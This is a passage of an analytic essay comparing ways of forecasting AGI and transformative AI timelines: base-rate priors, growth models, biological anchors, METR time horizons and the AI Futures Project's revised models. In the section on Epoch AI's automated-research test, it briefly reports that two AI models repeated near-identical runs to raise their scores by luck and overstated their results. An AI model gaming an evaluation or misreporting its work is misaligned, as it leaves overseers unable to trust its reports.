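| N | Chance of AGI in 1957–1966 | Chance of AGI in 2027–2036, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure should greatly lower the estimate of someone who started with N = 2, but barely change that of someone who started with N = 1,000, who never expected success so soon. This limits the common sceptical argument that AGI must be far off because people have long tried and failed to build it. Davidson calculated in 2021 that past failure alone could not justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. Anyone who puts it at 1% must have some other reason, such as a belief that AGI was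 always likely to take many centuries.

The number of virtual successes matters less. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 1/100 chance per year and then sees 50 failures. The chance falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/105 with ten, and 1/600 with a tenth of one. Davidson found the drop to 1/105 unreasonably small, because 50 failures should count for something, and the drop to 1/600 unreasonably large, because 50 failures are no great surprise when the yearly chance is 1/100. He preferred to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes. For N = 300, moving from 1 to 0.5 lowers his original estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

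Moving the start date to 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's, has a similarly small effect when N is 300. The effect of a very early start date depends on how years are weighted. If every year counts equally, starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since then, adds thousands of years of failure and lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%. This assumes that a year in ancient Egypt had the same chance of producing AGI as 2020. When Davidson instead weighted each year by technological progress or economic growth, the whole period before 1956 counted for only about 140 to 220 modern years, and the estimate for N = 300 was near 3%.

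### Choosing N from reference classes

The answer therefore depends mostly on N, and the outside view is used to choose it. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson's shorter account of the same work, draws on four reference classes.

Davidson gave most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. Science has sometimes moved very quickly. Nobody knew of the strong nuclear force in 1930, yet there was an atomic bomb by 1945. People first managed controlled powered flight after 1900 and had walked on the moon by 1969. The full report lists 11 achievements, with a median completion time of 75 years. From a cautious reading of this class, Davidson estimated a 25% chance of AGI in the first hundred years of effort, which corresponds to N = 300. From an optimistic reading, he estimated a 50% chance within fifty years, or N of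 about 50.

The second class consists of technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson counted two: the Neolithic Revolution, which brought farming, and the Industrial Revolution. He assumed that such events are more likely in years when technology improves faster, so that a year of 2% progress is twice as likely to bring one as a year of 1% progress. On that assumption, the chance of a transformative development in 1957 was between 1/130 and 1/40, far higher than two events in ten thousand years would suggest on their own. AGI is only one development that could transform society, so its chance should be lower, and Davidson used the cautious end of the range as a ceiling.

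Davidson used the other two classes mainly as checks. In 2020, researchers were pursuing perhaps ten technologies that could transform society. If the method gave each a high chance, it would predict too many breakthroughs, so N should probably be at least 100. AI Impacts had found that a notable unsolved mathematical conjecture had roughly a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year. Those data were the best of the four sets, but Davidson doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

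He settled on N between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his best single guess, and said that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, gives his first-trial probability as 4%. That is actually the chance by 2036 that follows from a first-trial probability of 1/300.)

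The first reference class is the weak point. When N is 300 and there is one virtual success, the chance of AGI reaches one half only after 299 years of effort, whereas the 11 achievements on Davidson's list took a median of 75 years. His reasons for the difference are that the list contains only successes and that AGI may be a harder goal than most of them. Both reasons are sound, but they don't determine how large the correction should be. If AGI were typical of the list, N would be about 76 and the chance of AGI in 2027–2036 would be 6.5% instead of 2.6%.

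A proper base rate would need a list of goals drawn up before anyone knew which ones would succeed. Davidson suggested collecting the ambitious predictions made from 1850 to 1920 and counting how many came true. He also suggested testing the whole method on what people in 1920 expected of their century, but he had done neither. His reviewers proposed other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, making cheap gold from lead and flying to the moon. Of these three, only flying to the moon has been achieved, so a forecaster who took that class seriously would presumably choose a much larger N.

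### Counting effort instead of years

AI research involved a handful of people in 1960 and tens of thousands in 2020, so Davidson counted trials in units of effort as well as in years.

The obvious unit, one year of one researcher's work, would make almost all the trials recent and concentrate the forecast in a short period. Davidson instead counted percentage increases in all the research done so far. He took this from a standard economic model of research:

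rate of progress in A = δ × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ determines whether earlier progress makes further progress easier or harder. Data on twentieth-century research suggest that φ is below 1, in which case the equation has the solution A = k × R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is the total number of researcher-years so far and k is another constant. A 1% increase in R then always raises A by the same percentage, whatever the value of R. (If φ is 0.5, A rises by 2.01%.) Davidson also assumed that every 1% increase in A has the same unknown chance of bringing AGI, so every 1% increase in R has a constant chance too.

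To connect this with calendar years, he needed a normal rate of growth. The effective number of US researchers grew by an average of 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, so he counted a year of 4.3% growth as one trial. AI was growing faster. In the AI Index, his preferred source, the number of published papers rose by about 11% a year, so each year counted as about 2.5 trials. That makes about 159 failed trials in the 64 years to 2020 and 40 more trials in the 16 years to 2036. With N = 300, the formula gives 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%, compared with 4.2% when each year is one trial.

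The number of future trials rises by a factor of two and a half, but the estimate only doubles because faster growth also means more failures in the past. Davidson's sources put the growth rate between 3% and 21% a year, which would make the chance of AGI by 2036 between 3% and 11%.

Defining trials by computation gives even higher estimates. Davidson measured computation by the largest amount anyone had used to train a single AI system. He converted this into trials using an OpenAI study of a standard image recognition test. Better methods had cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings, while total AI research had roughly doubled. He therefore treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation, which makes a trial an increase of a little over 20% in the largest training run.

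Computing power became about 100 billion times cheaper between 1956 and 2020, and Davidson expected it to become another hundred times cheaper by 2036. On that assumption, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 7% if developers spent $100 million on the largest run by then, and 13% if they spent $100 billion. He averaged these with results based on how much computation a brain performs in thirty years of life, or all of evolution performed, and got 15%. (Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model is also based on brain comparisons, and gave slightly higher chances for the coming decades.) Davidson conceded that by this stage his method is no longer a pure outside view, because it relies on a theory of what drives progress in AI.

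### The published results

Davidson combined the versions by giving each one a starting weight and then adjusting the weights to reflect that AGI had not arrived by 2020. A version under which this had a 50% chance of happening keeps twice as large a share of its starting weight as a version under which it had a 25% chance. He also reserved some weight for the possibility that AGI is impossible.

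| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, with trials as years | 1,000 | 300 | 100 |
| Starting weight on years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Starting weight on researchers | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* gives another point on the central curve, 13% by 2060. Davidson acknowledged that he chose the weights by intuition. He regarded the low and high columns as fairly extreme because they combine several cautious or several aggressive choices, respectively.

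Giving some weight to AGI being impossible also provides a reason to avoid a high first-trial probability. If someone starts with a 20% belief that AGI is impossible and otherwise uses N = 10, the failures to develop it up to 2020 raise that belief to 67%, compared with only 29% for N = 100. Someone who finds the rise to 67% ridiculous cannot have believed the high first-trial probability that N = 10 implies.

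### What has changed since 2021

The 8% figure is out of date because it covers 2021 to 2036, and several of those years have passed. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would drop to 4.6%. Most of that drop is due to there being fewer years left.

Some inputs have grown faster than he allowed for. His cautious assumption was that the largest training run would cost $100 million in 2036. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 had already cost more than that.

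Past growth that did not produce AGI enters the formula as failed trials, and only future growth adds to the chance, so faster growth does not necessarily raise the estimate. The following calculations are illustrative and do not come from Davidson. They use his conversion rates, a 1956 start, N = 300 and one virtual success, and assume that 2026 ends without AGI. The computation rows also assume, as a round number, that the largest training run has grown a thousandfold since 2020, when GPT-3 was the largest.

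| Trials counted in | Assumed growth | Chance of AGI in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Years | None needed | 2.6% |
| Researchers | 11% a year throughout | 5.0% |
| Researchers | 11% a year to 2020, then 21% a year to 2036 | 8.5% |
| Computation | Another tenfold by 2036 | 2.0% |
| Computation | Another 100,000-fold by 2036 | 9.4% |

The last row continues the assumed pace of 2020–2026 for ten more years, and it gives almost five times the chance in the row above it, where growth slows to about 26% a year. So on this method, the case for AGI by 2036 depends heavily on whether the expansion of AI research and computing can continue. A forecaster who expects money, electricity or chips to run short should give a much lower number than one who expects the boom to go on. (The researcher rows also count only people, and leave out any research that AI does itself.)

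### Objections to the method

Research builds on earlier research, so treating it as a series of identical attempts looks wrong. Davidson's basic model gives the first year the highest chance of AGI, yet nobody could have built AGI in 1957, and the chance was surely higher in 1970. A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* on the forum LessWrong objected that it makes no sense to talk about a clear-cut "first trial" and that the result is useless.

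Davidson replied by building models in which AGI needs several separate achievements, in any order or one after another. He set them to give the same chance of AGI in the first hundred years as the basic model. Their annual chances were much lower than the basic model's in the early years, as they should be, but within a factor of two of it after a few decades. For N = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% in the basic model to 5.4% with two required achievements and 6.9% with a hundred.

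This is a fair answer to the complaint about 1957. It also answers much of the complaint about first trials, because one can treat the formula as a curve describing how much effort AGI might take, and choose N by estimating how long the effort would take to have an even chance of success. But the models agree only because they assume that nobody knows how many steps remain, so there could be just one. If a forecaster knew that three independent problems had remained unsolved since 1956, even Laplace's generous rule would put the chance of solving all three by 2036 at 0.8% instead of 20%. That example is also extreme, since it assumes that solving 997 of 1,000 problems would tell us nothing about the last three.

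The economist Robin Hanson made a more specific criticism in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020). If the true distribution is a hump, low at first, higher in the middle and low again at the end, a curve that only falls from its starting point may still get the median roughly right, but it will be least accurate in the early years. The report's main result, the chance of AGI by 2036, covers those early years. Davidson argued that any other reasonable curve with the same inputs would change his results by less than a factor of two, though he admitted that the argument was not conclusive. A factor of two would still allow anything from 4% to 16%.

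Other reviewers objected to expressing so much ignorance as a single probability. A person can give 50% to heads because they know the coin is fair or because they know nothing about it, and the number is the same in both cases. One reviewer wanted to keep several probability distributions, with a weight on each, and to choose actions that limit the worst regret. Davidson replied with an example in which this rule and maximising the average lead to different choices. Suppose investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. AGI is near under one of five equally weighted distributions and far away under the other four. Investing is then worth 3/5 on average, less than 1, so someone maximising the average would not invest. But the worst regret is 1 from investing and 2 from not investing, so someone limiting the worst regret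 would invest.

The example shows that people can agree on all the probabilities and still disagree about what to do, but it doesn't show that 8% is wrong. The reviewer called that estimate about as reasonable as any other, if one had to give a single number. Two more reviewers thought the stated precision was misleading and wanted a wider range. Davidson himself saw no meaning in any digit after the first, and the range of 1% to 18% summarizes his findings better than 8% does.

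The method's most important limitation is that it ignores what AI can do. This was deliberate, since the isolated person's estimate is a starting point to update with technical evidence. In 2021 Davidson thought that leaving out this evidence made his near-term estimates too high, because AI was nowhere near human performance at running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research, and he did not expect that to change within a few years. But the omission can also make the estimates too low. Even if AI came close to passing every test in the definition of AGI, another year without AGI would still lower the estimate slightly.

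For the same reason, the method barely distinguishes between goals of different difficulty. A somewhat easier version of AGI would belong to the same reference classes and would probably get the same N. It is better to measure the rate of progress directly when possible, as forecasters do for the number of transistors on a chip. Base rates are most useful when nobody can say how far away the goal is.

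### Economic growth as a reference class

A change as large as transformative AI should be visible in world economic growth, as the Industrial Revolution was. Some economists have therefore studied the whole history of growth to judge whether another such change is likely.

Over the very long run, economic growth seems to have sped up. A standard explanation, which the economist Michael Kremer tested in 1993, is that a larger economy supports more people, more people have more ideas, and more ideas enlarge the economy. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the economy's size, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 10, the one after that takes 5, and so on. Since 20 + 10 + 5 + … adds up to 40, output would become infinite within 40 years.

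In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, added random shocks to this model and fitted it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. The median date at which output became infinite was 2047. Infinite output is physically impossible, and Roodman took the result as a sign that the long-run record does not point to steady growth, and as a reason not to dismiss very large changes, rather than as a literal forecast. Growth since about 1970 has also been slower than his model predicts.

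Davidson examined the same question in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He defined explosive growth as the world economy growing by more than 30% a year. At 30%, the economy would double about every 2.6 years, compared with about every 23 years at 3%. The old feedback, in which more output led to more people and therefore more ideas, broke down when people in richer countries began having fewer children. AI that could replace human workers might restore it, because a larger economy could build more AI. Davidson concluded that economics gives no good reason to rule out transformative AI this century. Cold Takes uses the two growth studies to ask whether explosive growth is so far from normal that one should doubt any forecast that implies it.

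Two of the three academic economists who reviewed the final version of Davidson's growth report disagreed strongly with it. One thought 30% growth very unlikely, and the other put the chance at about 0%, arguing that limits on what people want to buy would take effect long before growth reached 30%. The third accepted that growth could become that fast but doubted that it would last. Two reviewers from outside academic economics found little to dispute. The sceptics mostly argued from how modern economies work, and one openly appealed to intuition, so their reviews are better read as expert opinion than as a refutation.

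The data are a more basic problem. Nobody measured world output in 5000 BC, or in 1500. The early figures combine rough guesses about population with assumptions about how much each person produced, so a smooth acceleration over thousands of years may partly reflect how scholars filled the gaps. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) makes this case and argues that the more reliable evidence fits a single large increase in growth around the Industrial Revolution at least as well as a steady acceleration. If this is right, the record contains a rare jump in growth with its own causes, and there is no trend to extend to 2047.

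The better data, from recent times, suggest steady growth instead. Davidson notes how steadily US income per person has grown for 150 years, through electrification, cars and computers. A forecaster who uses those 150 years as the reference class will expect growth to continue at a similar rate, while one who uses the last twelve thousand years will expect it to explode around the middle of this century. The longer record weakens the argument that growth far above today's rate is too strange to consider, since today's rate would have looked impossible to anyone living before 1700.

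## Forecasts built on specific technical paths

Forecasters who take the inside view start from what AI can already do and what it takes to build it, which base rates leave out. They usually pick something measurable, such as computing power, estimate how much of it would be enough for AGI or TAI, and extend a trend until it reaches that threshold. They often have good data for the trend but rarely for the threshold, and the threshold causes much of the disagreement about these forecasts.

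### Biological anchors

The oldest forecasts of this kind use the human brain's computing power as the threshold. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second a brain performs, and predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level intelligence by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), similar reasoning led Ray Kurzweil to predict 2029 and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, to predict a 50% chance by 2028.

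Ajeya Cotra asked a different question in the biological anchors report she wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. She wanted to know how much computation it would take to *train* a system with abilities like a brain's. Her method has four steps:

1. Estimate how many operations it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020.
2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce that number.
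3. Project how many operations a dollar will buy in each future year.
4. Project the most that anyone will spend on a single training run.

TAI becomes affordable in the first year when the largest budget buys enough operations to train it. Cotra used a range of values for the inputs, so the result is a probability for each year.

For the first step, she used several comparisons with biology, called anchors. One was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, and another was the computation performed by the nervous systems of all our ancestors throughout evolution. She gave the most weight to anchors based on how much training a neural network about as powerful as a brain would need. That amount depends on how long the system must act before it learns whether it did well. If each piece of feedback takes a year of acting, training needs about 30 million times as much computation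 as it would with feedback every second.

Epoch AI reports that the resulting estimates run from 10^24 operations, the low end for the human lifetime anchor, to 10^52, the high end for the evolution anchor. As a rough calculation, suppose that spending doubles every two years, and that the price of computing and the number of operations required each halve every two and a half years, which is close to what Cotra assumed. Effective compute would then double 1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5 = 1.3 times a year, or grow tenfold every 2.6 years. At that rate, covering the 28 factors of ten between the lowest and highest estimates would take more than 70 years, and it would take longer in practice because spending cannot keep doubling. The forecast date therefore depends mainly on how much weight each anchor gets.

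With Cotra's weights, the median was 2052. The chance was 8% by 2030 and 78% by 2100.

When Cotra moved her median to 2040 two years later, she used essentially the same model but changed the threshold. She had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative, and she thought it likelier that larger versions of existing systems would be enough. Tom Davidson later kept the brain-based requirement but added AI's own contribution to research, and with his settings, his model also gave 2040. Computing and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. With newer data, his model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project.

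### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that such biological anchors do not constrain when AGI will arrive. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Evolution and engineers build things differently, so the amount of a resource one used is a poor guide to how much the other will need.

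Yudkowsky also argued that the computation required depends on what designers know. They might need very little if they understood intelligence deeply enough, but they might fail with any amount they could afford if they were missing some idea. Assuming that the requirement halves every few years cannot represent the discovery of a new approach. Yudkowsky noted that people had made similar calculations since Moravec, and that Cotra's median was about thirty years away, which he thought was a suspiciously common distance in AI forecasts.

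Holden Karnofsky replied the same month. He agreed that the anchors cannot pinpoint a date and said he used them mostly as a loose upper bound. He reasoned that if today's methods would probably work with enough computation, TAI should arrive by about the time that much computation becomes affordable, and any better idea would only make it arrive sooner.

Using the anchors as an upper bound is reasonable, but it supports a weaker claim than the one Cotra published. An upper bound can support "probably not much later than the 2050s", whereas a median of 2052 also implies that an earlier date is no more likely than a later one. The bound also fails if training runs out of something other than computation, such as useful data.

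Events have tested only the lowest estimates. GPT-4, released in 2023, was not transformative, although training it took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, more than the low end of the estimates based on a human lifetime. The AI Futures Project says brain-based forecasts have a "surprisingly good track record", but its main examples are Kurzweil's and Legg's dates, which have not arrived yet. The first date Moravec forecast for human-level AI passed without it.

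### Extrapolating time horizons

Cotra had to reason from biology partly because nobody had a good general measure of how capable AI systems were. Since 2025 many forecasters have used one from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, researchers first time skilled people on a set of tasks. They then run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time:

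chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when t equals h, and 80% when t equals h/4^(1/β), so if β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at about 50 minutes. The horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the horizon had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

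Extending this trend means counting doublings. The horizon must double about 6.2 times to grow from 27 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours, which is 74 times as long (log₂(74) ≈ 6.2). Reaching a working month of 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings, as the table shows.

| Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 9 months, about September 2027 | 22 months, about September 2028 |
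| 7 months | 18 months, about June 2028 | 43 months, about mid-2030 |

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an earlier essay, assumed that time horizons double every four months and projected that they would reach one working month at the end of 2027. The trend has run slightly ahead of that projection.

The 27 hours could be quite wrong without changing these dates much. Timing people on long tasks is expensive, and in January 2026 METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a 3.6-month doubling, that shifts the date by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However,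 ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

Whether the fast pace lasts matters much more. Cotra, who now works at METR, had to choose between the two rates in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run rate implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her guess to 24 in case the recent rate was faster. Less than two months later, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

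*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* attributes the faster growth in time horizons since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Companies were doing little of this training at first, so they could increase it very quickly. Once it takes up a large share of their computing, it can grow only as fast as their total computing. The essay therefore forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when the horizon was still growing about tenfold a year, but the reason for expecting one still holds.

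### Why a working year is not yet TAI

A one-year horizon on METR's graph would mean that AI succeeds half the time on year-long tasks of the kind METR tests. These are mostly software tasks that need little knowledge of a particular organisation and have answers that can be checked. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people often share the graph as evidence that AI may soon replace much of the office workforce, but a one-year horizon would not show that.

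Reinforcement learning is also easier on tasks with checkable answers, so progress on those tasks may not carry over to other work. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

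Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio stayed at 33, the horizon for real work would be about five doublings behind, or a year and a half at the current pace. But Naam found that the ratio was growing, which means that the horizon for real work is doubling more slowly than METR's, and that METR's slope would be the wrong one to extend.

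Forecasters also don't agree on what time horizon would be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, relies heavily on METR's trend but has wondered whether automating coding would require an 80% horizon of one month or one of a hundred years. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, which is three years at the recent pace and six at the older one. Even AI that could do any office task that takes a person a year would have to spread through the economy before it counted as TAI.

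### The AI Futures Project's models

The AI Futures Project tries to turn such trends into dates by also modelling how AI speeds up its own development. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate programming and then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. When it came out, Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year for this rapid takeoff, but his median was 2028 and his co-authors' medians were later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

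The group replaced the models behind the scenario in December 2025. The new one has three stages:

1. *Automating coding.* The model extends METR's trend to a guessed horizon at which AI could replace all of a company's programmers. It allows for slower growth in computing and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that doublings get easier.
2. *Automating research taste.* This is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes all the human researchers unnecessary.
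3. *Self-improvement.* AI does all the research, and the model calculates how fast its abilities grow from there.

The speed of the third stage depends mainly on whether each doubling of research speed takes more or less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 19 months when each takes 0.7 times as long as the last, and 13 years when each takes 1.2 times as long. The group used a ratio of 0.7 for *AI 2027*. In the new model, the median ratio was 1.2, counting only improvements in research taste, and 38% of the simulations had a ratio below 1. Growth in computing power makes the full result somewhat faster. Nobody has observed this stage, so the ratio comes from indirect evidence, such as how quickly AI has moved from average to top human performance at other skills.

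With median settings, the new model also moved the date for the "superhuman coder", a very strong form of automated programmer, from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke the change down roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of parameters, mainly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
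| Slower growth in computing and staff | 1 year |
| Treating computing for experiments as a limit on research | 1 year |

Part of the two-year item was a mistake. In the 2025 model, if AI doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. But ideas get harder to find, so in the equation Davidson used to count research effort, a single doubling of the workforce speeds up progress only for a while. The old code also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help in the next few years.

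The authors reported all this openly and said that fixing the model had changed their views more than new evidence had. The model may contain other errors of the same size, so any date it gives should be treated with caution. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, added about a year and a half to his median, partly for this reason. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent teams try to break influential models like this one.

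### The revisions of 2026

During 2026 the group's dates moved earlier again.

| When | Forecast | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

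*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change to faster growth in time horizons and a lower threshold for automated coding. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the 80% horizon he thought necessary for automated coding from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, the lower threshold alone, which was based on his impression of one model, brings the date forward by about six months.

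Critics attacked the assumption that time horizons grow faster than exponentially. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last and the first takes four months, then infinitely many doublings take 4/0.1, or 40 months. The horizon becomes infinite on the same date whether it started at one minute or one week, so the measured horizon hardly affects the forecast. The forecasters replied that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length. Its horizon will then have no limit, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point. That is a fair argument, but it does not show that the change will come soon. In December 2025, switching to plain exponential growth delayed Kokotajlo's date for automated coding by five years, to 2034.

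In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does. They now preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, expected the excess over 1 to double every five months, and guessed that automated coding corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

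The threshold is easier to defend for uplift than for time horizons, but the current level is harder to measure. In an internal survey, employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported an average speed-up of about 4x. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

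The November revision was a response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its earlier rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. That was ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, although Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, had put measured progress up to July at about 75% of the scenario's pace. The authors then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

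| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

They also gave a 35–65% chance, again barring a deliberate slowdown, that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

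### Disputes over the November forecast

The rough agreement between the methods is less reassuring because several of them use evidence from the same company. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central estimate. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes other forecasters who moved their dates earlier after reading the same report, so their revisions should not count as independent confirmation.

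The February 2027 result has a further weakness. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. Keeping only the simulations that match that speed-up therefore selects the most extreme ones. This is the right procedure if the model is sound and only its parameters were off, but a forecast that fails this badly is also evidence that the model is wrong, in which case the remaining simulations are not much use. The authors looked for the cause of the failure and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match a much smaller speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later.

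One of Tadepalli's (2026) two objections to the model's structure, in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, is that computing power for experiments may explain much of the acceleration. More trial runs would let the same researchers learn faster, but that gain would last only as long as companies kept adding computing power. This conflicts with METR's guess that AI caused most of the acceleration, and the redactions make it hard for outsiders to settle the question.

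Tadepalli also objects that the model treats general superhuman ability as one more step in AI research. People with long timelines often deny this, expecting a shortage of data from other kinds of work to hold AI back, and METR's report contains no evidence about that. The AI Futures Project calls its conversion from research ability to general ability very rough. Kokotajlo had answered a similar objection in December 2025, arguing that AI may be able to automate research before it overcomes its remaining weaknesses, such as learning slowly from experience, and that automated research would then overcome them. His answer works only if AI research can be automated without the missing abilities.

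Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested this directly by giving two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new way of training AI. It compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs so that luck would raise their scores, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably read about the human method still failed to match it.

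AI could double the pace of research at a company and still fail this test, because people at the company choose the problems and check the answers. But the two findings are hard to reconcile on research taste. In the typical simulation that matched METR's estimate, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Owen and Bye found that models relied on existing ideas and misrepresented weak results. Their evidence comes from a single task, and companies may have better private models, but it still counts against the earliest dates, which require research taste to be nearly solved. They also call recent progress "exceptionally fast", so the result is a poor guide to what models will do in a year.

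### Inside-view and outside-view models compared

In 2023 Epoch AI compared five published models, two of them based on the inside view. The figures come from the same review as those for Metaculus and Cotra, so the same caveats about interpolation and definitions apply.

| Model | View | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Inside | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
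| Whole brain emulation | Inside | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| Semi-informative priors | Outside | 6% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 |
| Economic phase changes | Outside | 3% | 8% | 21% | After 2100 |
| Counting past insights | Outside | 4% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 |

Whole brain emulation means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. It needs enough computing power, money and neuroscience, as well as good enough brain scans, and it arrives when the last of these is ready. If each had an independent 70% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance of having all four would be 0.7^4, or 24%. The phase-change model uses an estimate of how often the world economy has shifted to a much faster mode of growth, as it did with farming and industry. The last model starts from a guess at what fraction of the necessary discoveries people have already made, and assumes that the rest will come at the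 historical rate.

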